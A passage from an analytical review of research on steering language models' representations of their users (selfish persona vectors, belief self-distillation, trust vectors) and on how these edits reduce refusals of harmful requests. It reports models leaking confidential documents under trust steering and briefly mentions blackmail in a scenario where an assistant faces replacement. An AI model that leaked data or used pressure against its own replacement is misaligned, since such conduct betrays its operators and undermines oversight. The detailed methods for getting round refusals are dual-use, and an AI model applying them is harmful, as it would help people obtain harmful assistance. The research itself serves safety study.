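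The longer descriptions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues print give another reason to doubt that the vector changed the model's representation of the *user*. In one description, produced by subtracting the selfish vector, "they" ask for permission to access files, explain their own capabilities and offer to schedule appointments. This sounds much more like a software assistant than a considerate person, so the edit may have affected the assistant persona.

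In the example for adding the vector, which used the question about popular brands, Llama 2 wrote that it could not advise on harmful activities instead of giving a description. It also mentioned hate speech, which has nothing to do with the question. This looks like an ordinary refusal, as one would expect if the vector acted on refusal directly. The paper offers these passages only as illustrations, and two examples can't establish which account is right, but they fit the charitable-interpretation account less well than the shorter quotations do.

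The altruistic vector provides better evidence against a simple link between perceived intentions and refusal. Subtracting it produced the same kind of suspicious descriptions of the user as adding the selfish vector, but the response rate was 38%, only one point below the baseline. However, these descriptions came from the neutral source prompt. The paper gives none for the altruistic vector on harmful requests, where the result might have been different.

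Perceived motive could still play a role. In an ordinary steered run, the layers after the edit also start from h + v or h − v, and they may interpret it much as the model does in the target prompt. One test, which the paper does not report, would be to check whether the requests that Llama 2 interpreted more charitably were also the ones it began to answer. Because the vector is the same for every request, a match would be hard to explain as reading back the vector.

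Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separate judgement from refusal more directly in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They built one direction from harmful and harmless instructions and another from refused and accepted ones. Then they followed each instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A vector that makes the model judge a harmless instruction harmful should change the answer to "Certainly". If the vector only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. The harmfulness direction changed the answers and the refusal direction generally did not, though either could make models refuse harmless instructions. Running the same test with the selfish vector would show whether it changes Llama 2's judgement of a request.

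### Similarity to the refusal vector

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared the persona vectors with a refusal vector they had built from statements about declining to respond. In layer 13, the cosine similarity was 0.88 for the selfish vector, 0.76 for the power-seeking one and 0.74 for the unlawful one. The mean across personas was 0.59 and the median 0.62. These values are very high, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to 0. Vectors for how much a model trusts its user have turned out nearly perpendicular to refusal, so beliefs about a user don't always overlap with refusal this much.

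Much of the similarity probably comes from the yes-or-no format. The cosine between the refusal and fulfilment vectors was positive in every layer that the researchers plotted, although it should be strongly negative because the vectors have opposite meanings. It started at around 0.9, fell to about 0.4 in layer 15 and then rose again. The researchers attribute the early similarity to the words that the two sets of questions share, and the later rise to both vectors pushing the model towards "yes".

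The persona vectors showed the same pattern. The researchers compared added pro-social vectors with subtracted anti-social ones, which ought to point in similar directions, and found that vectors resembled one another more when they shared an answer than when they shared a meaning. This was visible in layer 5, stronger in layer 13 and slightly weaker after that. It may help to explain why subtracting an anti-social vector affected refusal differently from adding its pro-social opposite, since subtraction removes the push towards "yes" that addition supplies.

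A rough calculation shows how much the format could matter. Suppose every vector has a shared "yes" part, which makes up a fraction *q* of its squared length, and a part specific to its meaning. If *c* is the cosine between two vectors' specific parts, the cosine between the whole vectors is

q + (1 − q)c

If the specific parts of refusal and fulfilment are opposite, then c = −1, and the observed value of 0.4 gives q = 0.7. An irrelevant persona would then have a cosine of 0.7 with the refusal vector, which is above the reported mean. The selfish vector's cosine of 0.88 would correspond to 0.6 between the specific parts, while the figures for power-seeking and unlawfulness would be just 0.2 and 0.1. If the specific parts of refusal and fulfilment are instead unrelated, q is 0.4, and the selfish vector's cosine between specific parts would be 0.8. The true values could lie outside this range,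 since the assumption of one shared part is crude. The coffee vector's cosine with refusal would have directly estimated the format's contribution, but the paper does not list it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that the geometry of a persona vector predicts its effect on refusal, which is broadly true, but a vector's cosine with the refusal vector does not reliably predict how its effect ranks against the others. When they compared only vectors in which "yes" meant having the trait, the pro-social and anti-social ones formed separate groups from the middle layers onwards, and the selfish vector had the highest reported cosine and the largest effect. However, the power-seeking vector was slightly closer to refusal than the unlawful one, yet subtracting it raised the response rate by 3 points, compared with 9. The refusal vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it should have had the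 largest effect, but subtracting it also raised the rate by only 3 points. The researchers did not try to predict the effect of a new persona from its vector alone.

### Why the middle layers worked best

Steering changed refusal most in layer 13 of 40. The researchers' explanation is that early layers process how the words relate to one another, middle layers represent what the text means, and late layers mainly choose the next token. Their vectors fit this explanation fairly well. The pro-social and anti-social groups were indistinguishable in layer 5 and started to separate by layer 13. The refusal and fulfilment vectors were least alike in layer 15, close to where steering worked best.

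Clear separation can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups of personas were further apart in layer 27, where steering worked less well. An edit that late has few layers left to influence. The best layer is probably a compromise between how well the model has represented the trait and how much computation remains.

Zhao and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 are compatible with this. Activations at the end of the prompt did not clearly separate refused from accepted instructions until the later layers, whereas in Llama 3 and Qwen2 the separation appeared early. If the 13-billion-parameter version is similar, an edit a third of the way through would come before the model's refusal was fixed. The best layer to edit in Llama 2 might then not correspond to the best layer in newer models.

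The strength of the steering could also matter. With a fixed coefficient, a vector may be large relative to the activations in one layer and small in another. The paper does not report the vectors' lengths in any layer.

### Why subtracting selfishness did more than subtracting refusal

The selfish vector is nearly parallel to the refusal vector, yet subtracting it raised the response rate to 53%, while subtracting the refusal vector raised it only to 42%. With 100 requests, this 11-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the two rates are treated as independent. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the results of adding the vectors are included. Response rates differed by 30 points between adding and subtracting the selfish vector, but by only 10 points for the refusal vector. That 20-point difference is about 2.1 standard errors. The selfish vector's larger effect is therefore probably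 real, but it could be partly noise.

The selfish and refusal vectors have a cosine of 0.88, so subtracting a selfish vector of length 1 moves the activations by 0.88 along the refusal vector's direction and by √(1 − 0.88²) ≈ 0.47 at right angles to it. Subtracting the selfish vector gained 14 points, while subtracting the refusal vector gained 3. If both vectors had the same length and only movement along the refusal vector mattered, subtracting the selfish vector should have gained slightly less than 3 points.

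The selfish vector may be longer. If the gain is proportional to the distance moved along the refusal vector, the selfish vector would have to be 14/(3 × 0.88), or about 5.3 times as long. The same calculation for adding the vectors, which lowered the response rate by 16 and 7 points, gives a ratio of 2.6, but the sampling error is large enough that a single ratio could account for both results. Anyone who has the vectors could easily test this explanation by measuring their lengths, but it can't be tested without them.

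The refusal vector may also be a poor measure of refusal. At least one of the questions used to build it had lost its negation. If many had, its refusal-related parts would have partly cancelled, while the push towards "yes", present in every pair, would have remained. The selfish vector's high cosine with the refusal vector would then be weak evidence about refusal, and its effect might come mostly from the part at right angles to the refusal vector. Cancellation would also have shortened the refusal vector, so poor quality and a difference in length could easily occur together.

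Zhao and colleagues built their refusal direction from the model's activations on instructions it had refused or accepted, without using questions about willingness. In the smaller Llama 2, steering with this direction made the model refuse harmless instructions far more often than steering with their harmfulness direction did. A refusal vector built the same way for the 13-billion-parameter model might well have outperformed the selfish vector, and its cosine with the selfish vector would be more informative than the existing cosine of 0.88.

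Ghandeharioun and colleagues favour a separate route through perceived motive, in which the model assumes better intentions, judges the request less harmful and therefore answers it. The geometry is compatible with this explanation. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in the smaller Llama 2, so a vector with a cosine of 0.88 with refusal could still have one of up to 0.56 with harmfulness.

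They also found that persuasive rewording of harmful requests sometimes led models to represent the requests as harmless. Other attacks weakened the refusal signal and often left the judgement of harm in place. Some prompts can therefore affect whether a model refuses by changing its judgement of harm, but nobody has shown that the selfish vector works this way.

The published data aren't enough to tell which of these three explanations is correct, and more than one may be. The data count only against the simple account in which the vectors are equally long, the refusal vector captures refusal well and nothing else matters. The explanation with the most independent support is that the refusal vector is poor, because its construction has a visible fault and subtracting it raised the response rate less than adding the irrelevant coffee vector did. To test whether the selfish vector works by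 a route separate from refusal, researchers could build a better refusal direction from refused and answered requests, remove the part of the selfish vector that lies along it, and steer with the remainder. If the remainder had no effect, the selfish vector would have worked mainly by capturing refusal better than the original refusal vector did.

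## Changing whether the model takes its user to be benign or hostile

Holmov and colleagues built their vectors from what a model had inferred about people in ordinary conversations, rather than from yes-or-no questions like those behind the Llama 2 vectors. They edited the model's belief about whether the user means harm, which has a more obvious bearing on refusal. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, cut refusals by more percentage points than Ghandeharioun and colleagues did in Llama 2, though on a different model and different requests.

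### Passing beliefs from one copy of a model to another

The method uses two copies of the same model, and training leaves the weights of both unchanged. The first copy, the teacher, reads a conversation from a public collection such as WildChat, which contains people's conversations with ChatGPT, and then answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 attributes, of which five are demographic and eight concern the user's motives, mood and way of dealing with AI. One question is about the user's most likely underlying intent, with "good-faith" and "abusive" as possible answers.

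Holmov and colleagues varied the wording, rotated the options so that every answer appeared under every letter, and averaged the probabilities. The model's answers about intent were the most consistent, matching the majority answer in 92% to 95% of the versions.

The second copy, the student, gets the questions but not the conversation. All it learns about the user comes through two linear maps, which are tables of weights. The *read map* A takes the teacher's activation *h* at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and compresses it into 128 numbers called the user vector:

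v = Ah

The *write map* B expands these 128 numbers back to full length, and the researchers insert the result, Bv, into the student's activations. Training adjusts both maps to minimise

D(teacher's answers, student's answers given Bv)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the teacher gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 after reading a conversation, while the student, knowing nothing, gives it 0.6. Successful training brings the student close to 0.9, and the same 128 numbers have to do this for all 13 attributes.

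After training, researchers can read the user vector with a simple classifier or edit it. To change the intent the model attributes to the user, they average the user vectors from conversations in which the model took the user to be benign, and subtract the average from those in which it took the user to be adversarial. They then pass a multiple of the difference through the write map and into the activations. This resembles contrastive activation addition, but the contrast comes from inferred beliefs about the user instead of paired prompts.

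The student isn't given the conversation, so the user vector must contain enough information to reproduce the teacher's answers, but that information need not be a belief about the user. The student is a complete language model, so if the vector encoded only that someone had asked for help with fraud, the student could infer that the user was probably adversarial. Editing such a vector would change the model's representation of the request, which would in turn change its representation of the user.

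### How well the edits change beliefs

The table gives the percentage of the model's answers about the target attribute that each method flipped.

| Model | Learned user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

The learned vector did best in all three models, but its lead was much larger in Llama than in Qwen. For each edit, the researchers reported results at the coefficient that flipped the most answers while leaving no more than 15% of the questions without a usable answer, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. The comparison is still reasonable because they searched the same range of coefficients for every method. They also chose the layer by how easily they could read and steer the uncompressed activations there, which if anything favours ordinary steering.

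Much of the advantage comes from the trained write map, B. With the same user vectors and edits, B did better than a random map of the same shape on 85 of 86 edits in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo. Training found patterns that the model responds to unusually strongly, at least when it answers questions like those used in training.

In Llama, the edits also flipped 37% of untargeted answers, partly because related attributes overlap. The directions from adversarial to benign, from hostile to conversational, from sceptical of AI to trusting it, and from low to high tolerance of AI errors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. Making the model represent the user as benign therefore also makes it represent the user as friendlier, more trusting of AI and more tolerant of its errors.

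That overlap can explain only a small part of the 37%. Four of the 13 attributes have near-duplicates, and each of those has three among the 12 attributes that the edit should leave alone. If all attributes count equally, the near-duplicates contribute at most

4/13 × 3/12 ≈ 8%

which leaves about 29 points of movement in attributes with no such close relation to the target.

### What happened to refusal

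Holmov and colleagues tested refusal only in Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested whether the model's representation of the user predicted its refusals. For 390 prompts from a set of forbidden questions, they measured how far the user vector lay along the intent direction and gave this number to a classifier. The classifier was 88% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse. Given a random refused prompt and a random answered one, it rated the refused prompt as more likely to be refused 94% of the time. One would expect a strong association in any case, because a more harmful request makes its author look more hostile and also makes the model more likely to refuse.

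The second test involved editing the intent direction while the model read requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests designed to identify supposed jailbreaks that produce nothing useful. Each reply's specificity is scored from 1 to 5.

| Edit | Refusal rate (%) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 1.86 |
| Intent, adversarial to benign | 62 | 3.30 |
| Gender, female to male (control) | 87 | 2.06 |
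| Random vectors, mean of three (control) | 87 | 2.66 |

In the terms used for Llama 2, the intent edit raised the response rate from 2% to 38%. Both controls also raised it to 13%, so about 11 of the 36 points came from simply disturbing the activations. The remaining 25 points are a better estimate of the intent edit's own effect.

The random vectors matched the intent edit in size, but they would not show the effect of the trained write map if the researchers drew them directly in the space of full activations, as they did in the tests of belief. The gender edit, the other control, does go through that map, and it lowered refusal no more than the random vectors did. Holmov and colleagues conclude that "unrelated user attributes do not reproduce the effect", but they tried only gender. An attribute closer to intent, such as the user's emotional state, would have been a harder test.

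The paper doesn't state how many StrongREJECT requests it used. The gap between 87% and 62% would be about four standard errors with 100 requests and about three with 50, so it is unlikely to be due to chance unless the sample was very small.

The specificity scores separate the intent edit from the controls less well. Random vectors raised specificity by 0.80, more than half of the 1.44 gained from the intent edit. They could not have done this through newly answered requests alone. Even if each of the 13% that were not refusals had scored the maximum of 5, the refusals would need to average

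(2.66 − 0.13 × 5)/0.87 ≈ 2.3

for the overall mean to reach 2.66, assuming that it covers all replies. Without steering, refusals averaged at most 1.9. So random pushes made the refusals themselves more specific, perhaps because the model said more about why it was refusing or what it could offer instead. The score of 3.30 is poor evidence of how much harmful help the intent edit produced.

As the researchers increased the coefficient, refusal levelled off instead of falling to zero. They infer that the model's decision depends on both the request and its belief about the user. That is plausible, since a model certain that its user is benign could still refuse a request because it is harmful. But the plateau could also mean that the edit had stopped changing the belief, or that larger pushes had moved the activations into a range where the direction no longer represented the same thing. In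 the tests of belief, the largest pushes on Llama were nearly twice the typical length of an activation. Asking the steered model about the user's intent at each coefficient, with the harmful request still in the prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

Holmov and colleagues did not test the reverse edit, from benign to adversarial. The model already refused 98% of the StrongREJECT requests, so that edit could hardly have increased refusal, and a proper test would need harmless or borderline requests. The study shows that editing this direction can reduce refusal, but it didn't test prompts in which the user claims good intent, so it doesn't show whether the edit reduces refusal more than such a claim would.

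### Is it a belief about the user or about the request?

Holmov and colleagues stress that refusal changed while the harmful request stayed the same. The wording stayed the same, but the edit could have changed how harmful the model took the request to be. The refusal tests cannot distinguish this from a change in how the model saw the user, because each test used a single harmful request with no earlier conversation, so the request was also the model's only evidence about who was asking.

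The default user, decoded from the average user vector with each model's probes, was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only the benign reading was confident, at 0.98. So when a model infers an adversarial user from a StrongREJECT request, the request itself has presumably changed that default. Steering back towards "benign" may largely cancel the request's effect on the activations, including its effect on the model's assessment of harm.

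Zhao and colleagues found the judgement of harm and the refusal most clearly at different tokens, which provides a way to examine this. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. Harmful instructions that the model wrongly accepted resembled other harmful instructions at the first position and accepted instructions at the second. Harmless instructions that the model refused resembled other harmless instructions at the first position and refused instructions at the second. Omitting the closing markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal of harmful instructions from 96% to 59%, which suggests that much of the refusal forms in the last few tokens.

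If the intent direction tracked harm, it should follow the content of the instruction at the first position whether or not the model went on to refuse. If it tracked refusal, it should match the model's decision at the second position. Conversations where a hostile user makes a harmless request, or a benign user makes a harmful one, would best distinguish a belief about the user from both. For example, someone who has been abusive for several turns might ask for a recipe, or a courteous user might ask something dangerous. An intent direction that represented the user would indicate an adversarial user in the first conversation despite the harmless final request.

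Any method that infers intent from what people ask would face some form of this ambiguity, and people do learn about each other's motives that way. The model may form a single judgement of both the person and the request. If so, Holmov and colleagues are right that this judgement affects refusal, but their test does not show that inferred intent influences refusal "independently of the request itself", as they claim.

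### Stated attributes and inferred ones

The same study also examines how models represent users' claims about themselves. It builds on *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), which trained probes on the activations produced by user introductions, some of which explicitly stated an age, gender, race or economic status and some of which did not. To make a similar probe, Holmov and colleagues wrote four sentences for each value of each attribute, such as "I don't have much money", and put them before 100 ordinary tasks. The probe had to recover the stated attribute from the activations.

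They then compared this probe with one trained on the same kind of activations, taken from natural conversations and labelled with the model's inferred beliefs. The maximum score is 1, and chance is about 0.34.

| Model | Trained on claims, tested on claims | Trained on claims, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on claims | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
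|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Holmov and colleagues take the poor transfer from claims to conversations as a sign that claims can produce representations substantially different from those that arise naturally.

The near-perfect scores on claims are less impressive than they look because the same four sentences appeared in both training and testing, even though the researchers kept 30% of the tasks for testing. A probe could do well by recognising the sentences, without finding anything that corresponds to a belief about the user. Such a probe would fail on natural conversations even if the model represented stated and inferred attributes identically.

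Transfer in the other direction is more informative, and it suggests that the representations of stated and inferred attributes overlap. Llama's probe trained on conversations scored 0.72 on stated attributes and 0.70 on inferred ones. This would be very unlikely unless stating an attribute moved the activations along some of the same directions as inferring it. The overlap looks weaker in Qwen, where the score fell from 0.72 on inferred attributes to 0.58 on stated ones. A stated claim seems to share some features with an inferred belief and to add others, which a probe trained only on claims relies on.

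The 100 tasks were harmless, such as listing ways to conserve energy, so the model had little reason to doubt what the user said. These results therefore don't cover the case that matters most for refusal, in which a user claims good intentions and then asks for something harmful. The conversation-trained probe could show whether the model then judges the user by the claim or by the request.

Neplenbroek and colleagues did create conflicts of this kind, using demographics. In 14,000 simulated conversations, users introduced themselves and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. When the topics were neutral, the models largely retained the stated attributes, and probe accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 90% through six further rounds. When the topics were stereotypical of another group, the models sometimes placed the user in that group instead. Gemma 2 9B,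 for example, identified a user as a woman after he talked about clothing design, even though he had introduced himself as male. All three models they tested made some mistakes about gender in this way.

They then steered the activations along the probe's weights towards the stated identity, which effectively countered the stereotypes. Steering corrected the model's representation of the user when the user's own statement had not, so it might work better than a stated claim. However, these experiments concerned demographics and did not measure refusal.

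Stated claims are not always the weaker influence. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of conveying age, gender or race to seven models, including names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. On writing and advice tasks, the more explicit cues produced larger differences between groups. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question when given no information about the user. It also answered "yes" when given earlier conversations with people of any of three genders, but "no" when the user said "I am" followed by any of those genders. Since the answer changed whichever gender the user named, the statement itself must have had an effect. The long list of sentences describing a man, which made Llama 2 refuse most requests, may have worked in a similar way.

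Some evidence from newer models also suggests that stated and recognised facts about a user affect behaviour in different ways. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, gave Claude models the names, email addresses and affiliations of real and invented people. Stating that a user worked in AI alignment changed the model's behaviour, and so did giving the name of a well-known researcher. With reasoning switched off, the effect of the stated occupation weakened much more than the effect of the name. The stated occupation therefore seems to act partly through the model's reasoning, while recognising a name can change behaviour without it.

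Zhong and colleagues also found that a model can treat users differently on borderline requests even when it refuses them at similar rates. Claude Sonnet 5 refused well-known AI figures about as often as members of the public. But it was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, 7.3 percentage points less often and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. It was suspicious of Emily Bender 14 points more often and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. The researchers changed only the text available to the model, so they can't say which internal beliefs were responsible.

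### One direction or several

Holmov and colleagues' four safety attributes have nearly the same direction. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a more varied structure. It divides the user persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and splits each into narrower categories. According to its abstract, models encode these as coherent low-dimensional subspaces (small sets of directions) rather than as one generic user direction.

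The two findings could both be right. A model might represent many kinds of knowledge and emotion separately while representing the few attributes that bear on safety close together. The choice of questions also matters, because Holmov and colleagues offered only "benign" and "adversarial" for intent. Two users with different bad motives would get the same label, and averaging would remove the differences between them.

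The abstract reports that a prompt's position along directions within these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse it, and that editing along these directions changes the user profile the model infers. It does not report that the edits changed refusal, despite the word "modulate" in the title. A direction could predict refusal because harmful requests change both the inferred profile and the decision to refuse. Editing along it might then change the profile without changing the decision.

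The similarity between models also does not settle whether the refusal result generalises. Holmov and colleagues aligned the user vectors of Llama, Qwen and OLMo by rotating one model's set of 128 numbers onto another's. Where two models had disagreed about a user, the second model's probe decoded the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. They did not check the second model's answers or refusals. So far, Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in which they have shown that editing perceived intent changes refusal.

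## Changing how far the model trusts its user, including claims of expertise

A model can take its user to be well-meaning and still doubt what they say, since people misremember and exaggerate. It can't check most of what users tell it about themselves, so the effect of a claim depends partly on how much the model trusts the user's word. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, steered six open models of up to 70 billion parameters towards trusting or distrusting the user. Steering towards trust made all six refuse fewer harmful requests, but steering towards distrust clearly increased refusal in only one.

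### Distrust is not refusal

The researchers use a definition from a 1995 theory of trust in organisations, which describes trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control them. An assistant is vulnerable in this sense when it acts on a claim it can't verify, because its reply will be wrong or harmful if the claim is false.

The theory gives three grounds for finding someone trustworthy. *Ability* is competence in the relevant subject. *Benevolence* is meaning well towards the assistant or the people affected. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the other party accepts, which in these conversations mostly means giving a consistent account. A user whose stated deadline changes between messages gives the model a reason to doubt their integrity, but not their competence or intentions.

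Suppose a user says they have confirmed that the village hall is free on Saturday and asks for an invitation to a book sale. A model that trusts the user would write the invitation with Saturday's date, while one that doesn't would write the same invitation but mark the date as provisional. The replies differ only in whether they rely on the user's word about the booking. Neither is a refusal, because the user gets an invitation either way.

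Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations like this, each with a trusting and a distrusting final reply, and screened out pairs in which either reply refused or was unhelpful. Lasnier and colleagues checked 60 by hand, found no refusals, and agreed with the labels on which reply was trusting 88% of the time. Because the training pairs contain no refusals, any change in refusal that the vectors cause is a side effect of the training.

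### Learning the vectors

Contrastive activation addition averages the activations on paired examples. Lasnier and colleagues instead used *bi-directional preference optimisation*, which adjusts a vector until adding it favours the trusting reply and subtracting it favours the distrusting one. The model's weights stay fixed. For a trusting reply T and a distrusting reply D, training with the vector added minimises

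−log σ(β[log(p₊(T)/p₀(T)) − log(p₊(D)/p₀(D))])

where p₊ is a reply's probability with the vector added, p₀ is its probability without it, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. If the vector doubles the probability of T and halves that of D, the bracket equals log 4. With β = 1, σ then gives 0.8 and the loss is 0.22, compared with 0.69 for a vector that does nothing. When training subtracts the vector, T and D swap places. The researchers trained a separate vector for every layer at the same time and used them together.

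This procedure finds whatever makes the trusting reply more likely, whether or not that is a belief about the user. The researchers trained one set of vectors to act on the user's last message and another to act on the reply. Vectors added to the reply could simply make the model write with fewer caveats. Vectors added to the user's message leave the reply's tokens unedited, so they can affect the reply only through what the model takes from that message. Their effects are therefore better evidence that the edit changed how the model represents its user, and the tests on harmful requests used these vectors.

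This evidence is still indirect, because steering vectors applied to the user's message might act like an extra sentence, such as "no caveats, please", and produce a trusting reply without changing the model's representation of the user. Asking the steered model multiple-choice questions about the user, as Holmov and colleagues did, would help test this, but *TRUSTMI* reports no such check.

Adding either set of vectors made the replies more trusting in all six models, and subtracting it made them less trusting, according to a judge model that compared steered replies with unsteered ones on conversations held out from training. The judge agreed with human raters on 78% of a sample of 60 comparisons.

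### Refusal on harmful tasks

The main test of refusal was AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks in which a user asks an agent to do something harmful that takes several steps. An agent here is a model that can call tools, for example to send email or move money. The researchers added the vectors to every user message and every tool output, at strengths from −2 (least trust) to +2 (most trust). The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each model refused.

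| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 51.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 37.5 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1 | 61.0 | 44.9 | 24.4 | 6.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.1 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 46.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 55.9 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 45.8 | 39.2 |

Steering changed Llama 3.1 70B the most, lowering its refusal rate by 39 points at the highest trust and raising it by 25 at the lowest. In the other five models, the highest trust lowered refusal by 8 points on average and the lowest raised it by only 2. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, none of the five increased its refusals by more than about one and a half standard errors, and OLMo 3 7B refused 6 points less often when it trusted its user least. The decreases at high trust are more convincing, exceeding two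 standard errors in both OLMo models. Llama 3.1 70B's larger changes can't be explained by its refusal rate having more room to rise or fall, because three of the other models also refused between 50% and 61% of the tasks without steering.

Lasnier and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the harmful score, which grades how much of each harmful task the agent carried out.

| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
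|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.3 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 26.9 | 27.9 | 29.5 | 31.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 44.5 | 45.4 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.2 | 16.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.7 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 7.1 | 12.0 | 15.9 | 19.8 | 22.9 |

Distrust lowers the harmful score in every model, but the score can also fall because an agent gets less done, even when it doesn't refuse more. At −2, OLMo 3 7B's harmful score fell by four-fifths, although the model refused fewer harmful tasks than before. Its score on matched harmless tasks fell by almost as large a share, from 30.3 to 7.2, and it didn't refuse more of them. In this model, distrust seems to have stopped the agent from carrying out tasks of any kind.

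Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case of a selective effect. At −2, its harmful score fell by 56%, from 25.5% to 11.2%, while its score on harmless tasks fell by 22%, from 44.8% to 35.0%. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from under 1% to 13%. The milder setting of −1 gave a better trade-off. It produced almost two-thirds of the reduction in the harmful score, while lowering the harmless score by only 3.4 points and leaving refusals of harmless tasks at 2%. At +2, the model scored 42.5% on harmful tasks and 47.7% on harmless ones, so it treated the two almost alike.

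The researchers also tested Qwen 3.5 9B with reasoning on, so that it wrote out a chain of thought before acting. More trust still increased the harmful score and reduced refusals. Steering toward distrust, from 0 to −2, lowered the score on harmless tasks by only 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 with reasoning off. The researchers suggest that reasoning limits the damage steering does. That may be right, but they also let the reasoning model write up to four times as much, and they ran this test on only one model.

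*TRUSTMI* does not compare steering with prompting. The researchers didn't tell the models to trust or distrust their users, or add users' claims about themselves to the harmful tasks. So the experiment doesn't rule out that a system prompt saying every user is a verified employee would lower refusal as much as the strongest steering did. The researchers also didn't test steering with random vectors.

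### Believing the user or doing what they ask

One AgentHarm task openly asks the agent to launder money. The user makes no reassuring claim for the model to believe, and taking them at their word only makes the harm more certain. Yet OLMo 3.1 32B, which refused this task without steering, made the transfers at +2. The trust vectors therefore seem to affect the model's willingness to do what the user asks as well as its belief in what the user says. The model might also have become more willing to assume good motives, since benevolence was one of the grounds for trust in the training pairs, but the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

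Results on a second benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, suggest that trust affects the model's willingness to comply. In this benchmark, an assistant learns from emails that the company is about to replace or restrict it. When an outsider asked for confidential documents, most of the models leaked them more often with more trust. In the version that gives the assistant no particular goal, Llama 3.1 70B leaked them in none of 25 runs without steering and in all 25 at +2. More trust did not generally increase blackmail, which nobody in the scenario requests. Each version is a single prompt run 25 times, so the percentages apply only to these prompts, not to leaking in general.

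### A general tendency to doubt

Lasnier and colleagues warn that their vectors may have captured something that merely accompanies distrust, such as doubt. The distrusting replies in the training data tend to add conditions and suggest double-checking, so a vector derived from them could make the model cautious about anything.

In AgentDojo, the user's task is harmless, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Although the vectors came from conversations with users, adding them to tool outputs as well as the user's messages protected the agents. Steering both at −2 reduced the share of successful attacks on Qwen 3.5 27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. Steering only the user's messages did not make attacks less successful, and on Qwen 3.5 9B their success rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%.

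The vectors affected only how the model treated the text where the researchers applied them. Adding doubt at the user's message did not make the model more careful with web pages, which suggests that the vectors don't make it doubtful in general. The same vectors also worked on text from an attacker whom the model had no reason to confuse with its user. They probably represent something like "this text is safe to rely on", whoever wrote it, which is broader than a trait of the user persona.

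Strong steering lowers accuracy partly for reasons other than doubt. On a set of hard reasoning problems, Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy fell from 22.6% to 13.3% when steered toward distrust at −2, and to 15.1% when steered toward trust at +2. Doubt might explain the first loss, but losses in both directions are what one would expect if large pushes disturb the activations. At ±1, average accuracy over four capability tests stayed within 2.7 points of normal.

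New training pairs could test the caveat directly if the cautious reply in each pair expressed doubt about something other than the user's word, such as a weather forecast or a figure in a textbook. If vectors from these pairs changed refusal as much as the trust vectors did, the change would have little to do with the user.

### What near-zero similarity to refusal can show

The trust vectors might also have changed refusal because they contained the refusal direction, as the selfish vector in Llama 2 may have. Lasnier and colleagues therefore measured the trust vectors' cosine similarity with a refusal direction, built by Arditi and colleagues' method, and with a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. The averages across layers were below 0.02 in size, and no single layer exceeded 0.11. This rules out the simplest explanation, that steering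 with the trust vectors just added or subtracted the refusal direction. However, they compared the directions only in the three smallest models, not in Llama 3.1 70B, where refusal changed most.

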